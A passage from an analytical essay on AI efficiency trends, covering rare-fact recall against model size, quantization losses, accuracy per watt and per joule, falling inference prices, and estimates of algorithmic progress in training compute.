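A model without access to outside information has to store the year an obscure museum opened, because nobody can deduce it from general principles. Choosing one year from about 500 plausible ones takes log₂ 500, or roughly 9 bits. Better training methods can't reduce this number much further, because knowing one museum's opening year barely helps predict another's.

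Skills are different because one procedure works for any number of questions. A model that has learned long division doesn't need to store the answer to each division problem. A model can learn the procedure more reliably from better training data, and a small model may be able to learn a more compact version of it.

The paper cites estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters could hold 60 billion bits, enough for more than 6 billion museum opening years if it stored only the years and not the museums' names. So the theoretical limit doesn't prove that current models are full. In practice they seem to store facts much less efficiently. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

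A model's knowledge also depends on its training text, which usually has to repeat a fact many times for the model to learn it. Li found that models were much better at naming well-known places and institutions than at giving their founding years, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

This may help explain why Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which does well on MMLU for its size, scored only 28.9 on Li's test, about what his fitted line predicts for a model half as big. Microsoft's heavy filtering of web pages may have improved the model's exam results but weakened its recall of rare facts, though the company's other choices could also have contributed.

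Reasoning at length before answering doesn't make up for missing facts either, though it may help a model retrieve facts it has stored. Li compared 30 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised the scores of 18 models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. It helped most with moderately rare facts and not at all with the rarest ones.

### Rare facts on a laptop

Li's results include all five models from the laptop series, so one can compare their recall of rare facts with their scores on the Intelligence Index:

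| Model | Total parameters | Intelligence Index v4.0 | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 10 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 16 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 | 56.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 33 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 284 billion | 47 | 73.0 |

From May 2024 to October 2025, the index score of the best laptop model more than tripled, while its recall of rare facts stayed flat. Downloading gpt-oss-120b gave laptop owners much better help with mathematics, but no better answers to questions about obscure museums when they were offline.

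DeepSeek V4 Flash did score much higher than Llama 3 70B, by 16 points. It has four times as many parameters, which would account for about 10 of those points. The other 6 are harder to explain. On Li's fitted line, its score matches that of a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, so DeepSeek may have found a better way to train facts into a model of V4 Flash's size. However, V4 Flash is one of the largest outliers in Li's data, and he tested it on a server, not in the heavily compressed version that fits on a laptop.

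In mixture-of-experts models, recall depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Among the 41 such models in Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explain 41%. That makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. Active parameter counts also vary less between models, which would weaken their link to the score anyway.

The design therefore lets a laptop answer faster but not store more facts in the same memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters in total, scored 43.5 on rare facts. Llama 3 8B, a dense model released more than a year earlier, scored 43.8 with less than half the parameters.

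If the regression counts only active parameters, however, newer models gain 0.84 points a month, about two-thirds of what the densing law predicts. Li calls this gain an artefact, because newer models more often use a mixture of experts and so have more total parameters for the same number of active ones. That is correct if the aim is to measure how efficiently models store facts. But active parameters largely determine how fast a laptop generates text, so someone with plenty of memory and limited bandwidth can get more recall than before at the same speed.

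Better hardware would improve recall of rare facts, but only slowly. An RTX 5090 can hold a dense model about 40% bigger than its predecessor could, which would add 2 points on Li's test. Memory grew 14% a year between the last two top gaming cards. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 18 years and add 16 points.

### What low-bit storage costs

Quantizing a model to fit on a laptop could remove some of its factual knowledge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through a Compressed Lens* by asking three models 9,696 factual questions on subjects such as capital cities, company bosses and the parents of well-known people. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly at full precision and after quantization by several common methods.

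| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 63.0 to 63.2 | 60.1 to 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1 | 73.0 to 73.1 | 70.3 to 70.6, but 25.2 in one version |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 71.8 to 72.2 |

Storing parameters at 8 bits had almost no effect on scores. At 4 bits, the Qwen models usually lost about 3 points and Llama 3 8B lost nearly 6. Both losses are far larger than the 0.3 points Kurt measured for a 4-bit copy of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on five general benchmarks. The two studies used different 4-bit formats, but the comparison suggests that a model can lose factual knowledge without its general benchmark scores falling much.

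The losses were larger for facts that a model recalled less reliably at full precision. Every version of Qwen2.5 7B named all the capital cities correctly, but its accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 39% at full precision to 32–34% at 4 bits. One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 14B lost most of its factual recall, while two other copies at the same precision worked normally. The fault therefore seems to lie in how that file was made, which is a good reason to test a downloaded copy before relying on it.

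Even so, a larger model at 4 bits is usually a better use of memory than a smaller one at 8 bits. Qwen2.5 14B at 4 bits takes up about the same space as Qwen2.5 7B at 8 bits, but its two working 4-bit versions scored 7 percentage points higher on the questions.

Wang and colleagues got erratic results on a second test, which required models to combine two facts. Llama 3 8B scored 4% at full precision and 20% in one 4-bit version. Compression is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the test may be measuring something else, such as how a model phrases its answer.

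Low-bit storage may not harm facts more than skills. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate formulas for memorising knowledge, applying it and reasoning with it. Reasoning was nearly 40% more sensitive to the number of bits than the other two. The paper suggests that small errors build up over a long chain of steps. Kurt's most compressed 3-bit copy fits this explanation, since it lost 9 points on multi-step arithmetic but only 4 on average.

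The same paper finds that a larger model helps more with applying knowledge than with memorising it. This is consistent with Li's result about release dates, because a skill can depend heavily on size in any given year and still improve from year to year in models of the same size.

Wang and colleagues did not test anything below 4 bits, so the 2-bit laptop version of DeepSeek V4 Flash is much riskier. A parameter stored in 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits of information. If the higher estimates of how much models store are right, a model close to its limit would have to lose facts at that precision. The losses would come from the experts, which hold most of the model's parameters and probably most of its facts. The score of 73.0 is therefore best read as an upper limit for the laptop copy.

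### Looking facts up

A model that can search the web or a collection of files doesn't need to store every fact in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites 2023 work by Mallen and others that found models can look up less popular facts they fail to remember. Li also notes that a model with a search tool could score well on his test without storing the answers.

Looking up facts in stored text would suit a laptop, because text on a drive takes up no memory until the model reads it. A small model could also get better at finding the right page and extracting the answer, so with a search tool it could keep improving at questions about rare facts even if its own recall didn't. Li's paper doesn't measure how much of the gap a search tool would close for a laptop-sized model.

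Searching takes time and memory, because the laptop has to process the retrieved pages before it can answer and hold them in the model's context. The model also has to detect when it can't answer a question reliably without searching, which many small models do badly. On the fifth tier of Li's test, Gemma 3 27B answered 15% of the questions correctly and 85% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. Unless the software made it search first, a model like that could give a wrong date without looking it up.

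## Energy and price for a fixed level of performance

Two studies from November 2025 measure progress by the electricity or money an answer takes, which benchmark scores and parameter counts don't show. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the power that local models draw, and *The Price of Progress*, by researchers at MIT, tracks what companies charge to run models for other people. Both find large gains and try to separate the share due to better models from the share due to better hardware, which is much harder than measuring the total.

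### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide mean accuracy by mean power draw, so a model that answers 70% of queries correctly while the chip draws 200 W scores 0.0035 (0.70 ÷ 200).

The study tested more than 20 local models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters, on eight types of chip. Half of the roughly one million queries are prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, and most of the rest are reasoning questions from an existing dataset. Software measured the graphics processor's power draw 20 times a second. Such readings can be off by 10 to 15% and exclude the rest of the computer.

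Chat prompts rarely have one correct answer, so an AI judge compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model from 2025. A win or a tie counted as correct, which means that "accuracy" on half the queries is the share of replies judged at least as good as Qwen3-235B's.

The trend comes from three pairs of models and chips. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Year | Model | Chip | Queries answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
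|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The 5.3x rise in accuracy per watt is a doubling about every 10 months. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, which is a doubling every 15 months, and better chips contributed a factor of 1.7, which is a doubling every 31 months.

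Their abstract gives a higher figure of 88.7% for the share of queries local models can answer, but it counts a query as answered if any of about 20 local models got it right. With so many attempts, some correct answers could come from luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do far better than guessing and often make the same mistakes, so this calculation only illustrates how generous the rule is.

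The researchers acknowledge this selection effect. It helps explain why local models beat cloud models on three of the four query sets, since the study compared the best of more than 20 local models with the best of three cloud models. Graphcore Research, part of an AI chip company, adds in its review of the study that choosing the right model in advance and serving several models on one device is an unsolved engineering problem. For someone who runs a single model, 71% is the relevant figure.

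It also applies only to questions answered in one reply. The study's main results leave out work with tools and long documents, where local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

### How the study divides the gain

The 3.1x for models is 71.3 divided by 23.2, and the 1.7x for chips is 293 W divided by 171 W. The study thus attributes the whole change in accuracy to models and the whole change in power to chips. But the model and the chip changed together in every pair. Separating their effects would require running the old and new models on both the old and new chips.

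That experiment isn't fully possible, because gpt-oss-120b doesn't fit in the 2023 card's 24 GB of memory. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on hardware with more memory, but the effect seems small. The smaller gpt-oss-20b does fit, and it averaged 66.7% over the study's four query sets, compared with 72.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Using it instead would lower the gain in accuracy from 3.1x to about 2.9x.

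The 2023 baseline may also be too weak. The study lists it as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the name of a base model that Mistral had not trained to follow instructions, while the Llama model was instruction-trained. If the study did use the base model, it would have done badly on chat prompts regardless of its knowledge, and part of the 3.1x would come from instruction training, which was already common in 2023.

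Accuracy on these queries is already 71.3%, so it can rise by at most another factor of 1.4. Any further large gain in accuracy per watt would have to come from lower power.

The 1.7x for chips is the weaker of the two figures. Elsewhere in the same study, the accuracy and efficiency reported for four Qwen3 models imply that the M4 Max drew about 353 W, twice as much as with gpt-oss-120b. In a separate test on tasks in a computer terminal, the M4 Max drew 268 W with gpt-oss-120b itself. The choice among these values changes the result:

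| Assumed power of the M4 Max | Gain from chips | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 171 W | 1.7x | 5.3x |
| 268 W | 1.1x | 3.4x |
| 353 W | 0.8x | 2.6x |

The 1.7x figure is not a clean measure of how much chips improved. gpt-oss-120b may draw half as much power as the Qwen3 models because it uses few parameters per token, in which case much of the saving comes from the model's design and shouldn't count as hardware progress. If it doesn't draw that little power, the 171 W figure is doubtful.

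The dates are also a problem, because the "2023" chip, the Quadro RTX 6000, was at least four years old by then. Nvidia's data sheet for it is from March 2019. Apple released the M4 Max in October 2024, five and a half years later. Over that period, a 1.7x gain is a doubling every seven years.

This makes the 31-month doubling time for chips a poor substitute for the trends Epoch AI measured across many chips, but casts little doubt on the finding that local models answer far more queries than they did in 2023.

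### Power and energy per answer

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Dividing accuracy by watts therefore leaves out how long an answer takes. A model that draws 60 W for ten seconds and one that draws 60 W for ten minutes get the same result if they are equally accurate, although the slower one uses 60 times as much energy. At constant power,

accuracy per joule = accuracy per watt ÷ seconds per answer

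Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule, which can rank models in opposite orders. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, Qwen3 32B has 21% higher accuracy per watt than Qwen3 8B, but the 8B model has 47% higher accuracy per joule. The chip draws about 253 W with either model, so the difference in accuracy per watt comes only from accuracy. Accuracy per joule also depends on the energy used per answer, which is roughly 11,800 joules for the 32B model and 6,600 for the 8B model.

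The difference between power and energy matters a great deal for reasoning models, which gain accuracy by writing more. If reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 70% and makes its answers ten times as long, accuracy per watt rises by 40% while accuracy per joule falls by 86%. Much of the recent progress on laptops came from such models, so a measure based on power understates the energy used to achieve it.

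On an iPhone 16 Pro, quantizing Qwen3 4B from 16 bits to 4 cut the power from 12 W to 9.5 W and the time per answer from 93 seconds to 37. Accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38%. Accuracy per watt rose by only 13%, but accuracy per joule nearly tripled, because most of the energy saving came from the shorter running time.

Accuracy per watt also makes a slow machine like the phone look better than it is, because it ignores how long each answer takes. With the same 4-bit model, an M4 Max drew 240 W and answered in 3.5 seconds. The phone's reported advantage in accuracy per watt is sevenfold, though the study's accuracy and power figures imply about 22-fold. In accuracy per joule, the advantage is only twofold, and the phone takes ten times as long to give a slightly less accurate answer.

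Measuring energy also changes how much of the improvement is attributed to models and how much to chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that accuracy per joule rose 18x in 16 months, with 3.1x from models and 5.9x from hardware. The hardware gain would mean a doubling about every six months, whereas computation per watt took 2.7 years to double in Epoch AI's data on general graphics processors.

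The likely explanation is that these figures don't describe consumer machines, so the 5.9x shouldn't be applied to laptops. For energy trends between April 2024 and August 2025, the study's appendix lists Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and L40S, all data-centre chips. The researchers attribute the hardware gain partly to HBM3e, a fast type of memory that the M4 Max doesn't have. Nvidia's data sheets for the A100 and the H200 are also three years apart, so if the comparison runs from one to the other, it counts three years of hardware progress as 16 months.

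A better test of the models alone would keep the chip fixed and measure energy per answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* comes closer to this by comparing pairs of same-sized models. It found higher scores for the same energy only when reasoning was turned off.

### The same model on a laptop chip and in a data centre

Running the same model on different chips separates hardware differences from model progress. Across the Qwen3 models, the B200 had 1.4x the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max, though the November 2025 summary gives 1.5x for Qwen3 32B. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, had 1.8x the M4 Max's accuracy per watt on the one model it was tested with. The gaps in accuracy per joule were larger, at 1.6 to 2.3x for the B200 and 6.5 to 7.4x for the SN40L, because these chips also answer faster.

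All these figures are for one query at a time. That is normal on a laptop with one user, but a data centre usually processes many queries together, so the chip can read each parameter from memory once and use it for all of them. With 64 queries at once, the B200's power rose from 255 to 883 W, but the energy per answer from Qwen3 8B fell from 6,449 to 548 joules.

At that setting, the B200 delivers 28 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule with Qwen3 8B and 31 times with gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy per watt would fall by a factor of about 3.5, because the chip draws more power and the answers are no more accurate. Measuring by watts would therefore show a loss, even though the setting is a very effective way to save energy.

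The chips' ranking can also change with the size of the data-centre system. Running the MiniMax-M2.5 model on terminal tasks, the M4 Max had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt of a server with eight H100s, but the server had three times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

### The price of a fixed score

Accuracy per watt can change with both the score and the power. *The Price of Progress* instead measures how much the price of reaching a fixed score falls over time.

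The researchers multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, from Epoch AI's data, by the lowest price per token at the time. They collected the prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, starting in April 2024 and running to the autumn of 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(S ÷ (1 − S)) + β₂t

where S is the score as a fraction of the maximum and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. If it is −1.67, the price is divided by e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The transformed score gives more weight to gains near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%.

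The study counts tokens, so it accounts for newer models whose tokens are cheaper but whose answers are longer. This is one reason it finds slower price falls than earlier work on token prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one of those earlier studies, which found yearly falls of 9x to 900x.

The main results cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems), and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. The table shows the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

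| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2x (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3x (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The study's headline figure, a price drop of 5 to 10x a year, comes from the first two results in the "all models" column. At those rates, the price halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that the price may have risen.

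The rate also depends heavily on the chosen score, so a single annual rate averages over very different markets. Among the best models on GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year, halving every two and a half months. In the lowest-scoring group, they fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year, halving every 16 months.

### Removing competition and hardware

A price can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit, even if the model costs as much to run as before. To limit this effect, the paper looks separately at open models. Any company can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the mathematics test, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year for all models but only 4.7 for open ones, which is consistent with shrinking profit margins explaining part of the faster fall.

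This is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of competition. Hosts of open models may also have had comfortable margins in 2024 and lost them as more companies entered the market. Some may sell below cost to attract customers. The researchers excluded prices of zero for this reason, but couldn't identify nonzero prices that were below cost.

They then divide the fall for open models by the improvement in hardware prices, which they describe as a 30% yearly fall in the cost of the same computing performance, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, 4.60 ÷ 1.43 leaves a fall of 3.22x a year, equivalent to halving every seven months. However, the title of their source, an Epoch AI page, refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would be a factor of only 1.3 and would leave 3.5x. Epoch AI's newer estimate for data-centre chips, 49% a year, would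 leave 3.1x. The choice of hardware rate therefore makes little difference.

The uncertainty in the price trend matters much more. Its 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75x a year gives a halving time of 4.4 to 19 months. That range is probably too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty in the hardware rate and because a model appears in the data again each time its price changes, although two prices for the same model are not independent evidence.

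The result also depends on the researchers' decision to drop any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. This makes sense for a buyer who always picks the best deal, but it raises the measured rate. For example, if prices for a given score varied randomly around a constant average, dropping every new model that was more expensive than an earlier one would make prices seem to fall.

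Without this filter, the price of open models on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After the hardware adjustment the factor is 0.85, meaning the typical open model needed slightly more computation for the same score. On the mathematics test, 1.9x a year remained. The researchers point out that developers often have goals other than a low price for a given benchmark score, such as speed. That may well explain the difference, but the 3x still describes the models with the lowest price for their performance, not open models in general.

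### Is the remaining threefold gain algorithmic?

*The Price of Progress* attributes the remaining gain of about 3x a year to better algorithms. It describes this as similar to the 3.1x that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to models, but the two results don't confirm each other. The 3.1x gain took two years, which is about 1.75x a year, while a price that falls 3.2x a year falls tenfold in two years. The 3.1x is also a rise in accuracy, while the other figure is a fall in price at the same accuracy.

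Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, used the 3.22x figure in October 2026 to estimate how quickly AI systems become more efficient to run. He considers it the right kind of measurement because it concerns the computation needed to run a model, but he gives it only half the weight in his estimate because it rests on two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period. The GPQA Diamond figure comes from only 35 price observations.

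The other half of the weight goes to three estimates of progress in training, which cover about a decade. Including them lowers the rate from 3.2x to about 2.5x a year, or a halving every nine months. The weights are judgment calls, and progress in training need not match progress in running models. But the criticism of the data seems right, because nineteen months of prices can't show whether a rate will last, especially when reasoning models spread during the same period.

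"Algorithmic" is also too narrow a term for what remains, because developers can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer or by having it learn from a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that raising training compute by a factor of 10 to 100 cuts the cost of running the model by about a factor of 10. On that estimate, a developer could cut the running cost by 3.2x just by spending 3 to 10 times as much on training. Customers would see the same fall in price even though the method had not improved.

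The remainder also includes gains from better ways of serving models. In the B200 tests, answering 64 queries at once instead of one cut the energy per answer by more than 90%, with the same model and chip. Hosts were already answering queries together in 2024, so the gain since then must be smaller, but any such gain looks like algorithmic progress in the price data.

### Why hosted prices are a poor guide to running a model at home

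Laptop owners get little benefit from a host's ability to combine queries from many customers. Greater use can make a hosted model cheaper, but it doesn't make the same model run faster or use less energy at home.

Hosted and home use also differ in memory requirements. Thousands of users can share a host's single copy of a mixture-of-experts model, so its price depends heavily on the number of active parameters, but someone running it at home needs enough memory for all its parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, could therefore set a new low price for a given score and still be too large to run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

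When a model runs at home, nearly all the expense is in buying the machine, and consumer memory became much more expensive in 2026. Based on figures from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an average answer from gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max takes about 17,000 joules, or 4.7 watt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs less than a tenth of a cent.

In August 2025, the study's list of hosted prices put gpt-oss-120b at 60 cents per million output tokens. AMD's 128 GB desktop, at its June 2026 price of $3,999, costs as much as 6.7 billion of those tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the desktop would have to run nonstop for more than four years to generate that many. Few people could justify buying it on price alone, though privacy and offline use may be reasons enough. For someone who already owns the machine, what matters is whether a better model now fits in its memory, since a fall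 in hosted prices doesn't change what it can do.

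## How much training compute a fixed capability requires

Only the developer pays for training, but the cost affects which models laptop owners can run. If a given capability takes half as much training compute as before, a developer with the same budget can release a better model, and more developers can afford to release one with that capability.

Estimates of how quickly the compute requirement falls vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1x to 300x a year. Much of the variation comes from the method. Researchers who compare released models usually find that the compute needed falls several-fold each year. Researchers who retrain old and new recipes side by side, which is affordable only at small scale, find a much smaller decline.

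### Comparing released models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, they found that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Most later work starts from this estimate, which covers only pretraining, the main training on large amounts of text before a model learns to follow instructions.

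Halving the required compute every 8.4 months reduces it by a factor of about 20,000 over ten years, close to the 22,000 that people often quote from this work. The interval is wide, so the ten-year factor could be anywhere from about 340, at 14.3 months per halving, to about 100 million, at 4.5 months.

The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study and wrote the Epoch AI review, now calls that clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

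Two similar estimates don't confirm the 8-month figure, because all three are for different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists the figure alongside halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The 6 months comes from a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The 7½ months comes from *The Price of Progress*, which measured the cost of running models, not training them.

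*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, takes a different approach. It uses the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in its original units, and assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Two models with the same compute but different capabilities must differ in b.

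To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three families of Meta's models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year, halving every 4.6 months.

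The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the rise. At k = 0.168, the rest would require about 4.5 times as much compute each year. Training budgets have grown at close to that rate, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

The least reliable part of this estimate is k, so the table shows the yearly fall in compute that each family's k would imply, with 95% intervals. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient but not necessarily the most capable.

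| Family | k | Most capable models | Most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2 to 10) | 8x (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1 to 10) | 4x (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7 to 50) | 30x (20 to 40) |

A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The central estimate for the most efficient models is 9x a year, with a range of about 3x to 40x. The top of that range comes from Llama 3.1, a model family the researchers were suspicious of but had no strong reason to exclude. Without it, the estimate for the most capable models falls from 6x a year to a little over 4x, based on the rounded figures in the table.

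The rate of improvement can be estimated from two models instead of a long series. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a gaming card, with about the same compute as GPT-3 from 2020, yet gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimated how much more compute earlier GPT models would have needed to reach that score, and from this that the compute efficiency of training improved 2x to 5x a year. Over slightly more than five years, that compounds to between about 40x and 4,000x.

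Ho's own best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. His guess is higher than most of these results because he tries to include the later stages of training, where reasoning models have made most of their gains but few developers publish their compute. He says the guess might change from one day to the next.

### Catching up with an existing capability

Training efficiency can mean how much further the best models could get with a fixed amount of compute, or how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, which is usually called catch-up progress. Catch-up progress matters most for laptop models, since they nearly always reach a level that larger models have already passed.

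Followers can catch up faster because they know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can use the leader's model to produce training data.

The obvious way to measure the fall in required compute is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. For models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored on the Intelligence Index, this method gives a median fall of about 16x a year across score levels and a weighted average of nearly 60x. At those rates, the required compute halves every 3 months and every 2 months, respectively.

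Two laptop-sized models from Alibaba show how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability can fall. Qwen3 30B-A3B outperformed Qwen 2.5 72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. However, the newer model reasons before it answers, so some of the reduction is offset by the extra compute the user needs for every question.

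The individual lines are unstable because each rests on a handful of models. Their slopes range from about 2x a year at one score level to 30,000x at another. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week apart in February 2025, reached the same score band, but Claude is estimated to have used far less compute. In a line that starts at Grok 3, this difference appears as progress over time, although training did not become ten times more efficient that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x and doesn't change the median.

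Errors in the compute figures also inflate the result. Developers of many models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. A model whose estimate is ten times too low looks like a record and sets the trend line, while an estimate ten times too high usually has no effect. Later models may also be better tuned to the tests. Catch-up on benchmark scores does seem faster than the older figure of about 3x a year, but for these reasons it would be a mistake to treat 60x as the rate at which methods improve.

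### The best score for a fixed training budget

If the compute needed for a given score falls many-fold each year, the best score available for a fixed amount of compute should keep rising. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. On four of six tests, the best score for a fixed amount of compute barely changed.

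They grouped models by their base model's pretraining compute, so all modified versions of one base model count as having the same compute. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only one model in fifty exceeds at a given amount of compute. They call this curve the capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics problems and 56% for MMLU-Pro.

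The researchers then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods ending in March 2025. The curve was stable on MMLU-Pro and on the tests of general reasoning, science and multi-step stories, where the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. The curve for instruction-following also shifted at first, though less.

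Comparing neighbouring periods is a weak test. If the compute requirement fell 3x a year, it would fall by only about a quarter in three months, which might raise scores too little to notice. The extra models are better evidence because they include releases up to March 2026. The curves fitted to the leaderboard still lay above nearly all of them, again with mathematics as the main exception.

Even there, the improvement came mainly from models with large training budgets, while models with little pretraining compute showed few signs of systematic gains. Leaked questions don't obviously explain the progress in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on the AIME 2025 competition with their scores on an older set of problems, and models released after the competition did not do significantly better on it than their older scores predicted.

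The leaderboard's scoring probably hides some progress. It marks the four stable tests by checking which answer option the model assigns the highest probability, so a reasoning model cannot reason before answering. Models write out a full response on the mathematics and instruction tests, so part of the difference between these and the stable tests may come from how the models are tested. Qwen3.6 27B's 88% on GPQA Diamond, in the laptop comparison, is far above this study's estimate of 42% as the attainable score on the wider GPQA set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

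Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve with model size held fixed instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test. The MMLU-Pro score rose this much even though it hardly improved for models with a fixed training budget. Training small models for longer would produce this pattern. The pattern is also consistent with the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that most of the newer models' advantage at equal compute disappeared once every model had been trained for the type of test.

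### Taking the gains apart by experiment

Released models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which change saved the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out by training small models themselves (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see what it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. If the older version needs 1.5 times as much compute, the newer one has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5x.

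Most of the changes helped very little. The larger gains, each under 2x, came from new ways of normalising the numbers inside the network and from a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts parameters during training. Different learning-rate schedules, which control the size of those adjustments, made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the step from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7x, but the researchers measured 7.9x when they combined all the changes. Multiplying that by published estimates of 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens gives about 76x. The older estimate of 22,000x is still some 290 times larger.

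### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs and compared how quickly the error fell as compute increased. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters and the largest had between 20 and 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute.

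The simplest scaling law explains why. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is a × C^(−b) for each design, and the transformer has the larger exponent b. Setting the two errors equal gives

gain = constant × C^(b_T ÷ b_L − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute and b_T and b_L are the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM. If the exponents were 0.10 and 0.075, for example, the gain would grow tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. If they were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. That is roughly what the researchers found when they undid four of the improvements made to transformers since 2017: the older version was worse by a constant factor.

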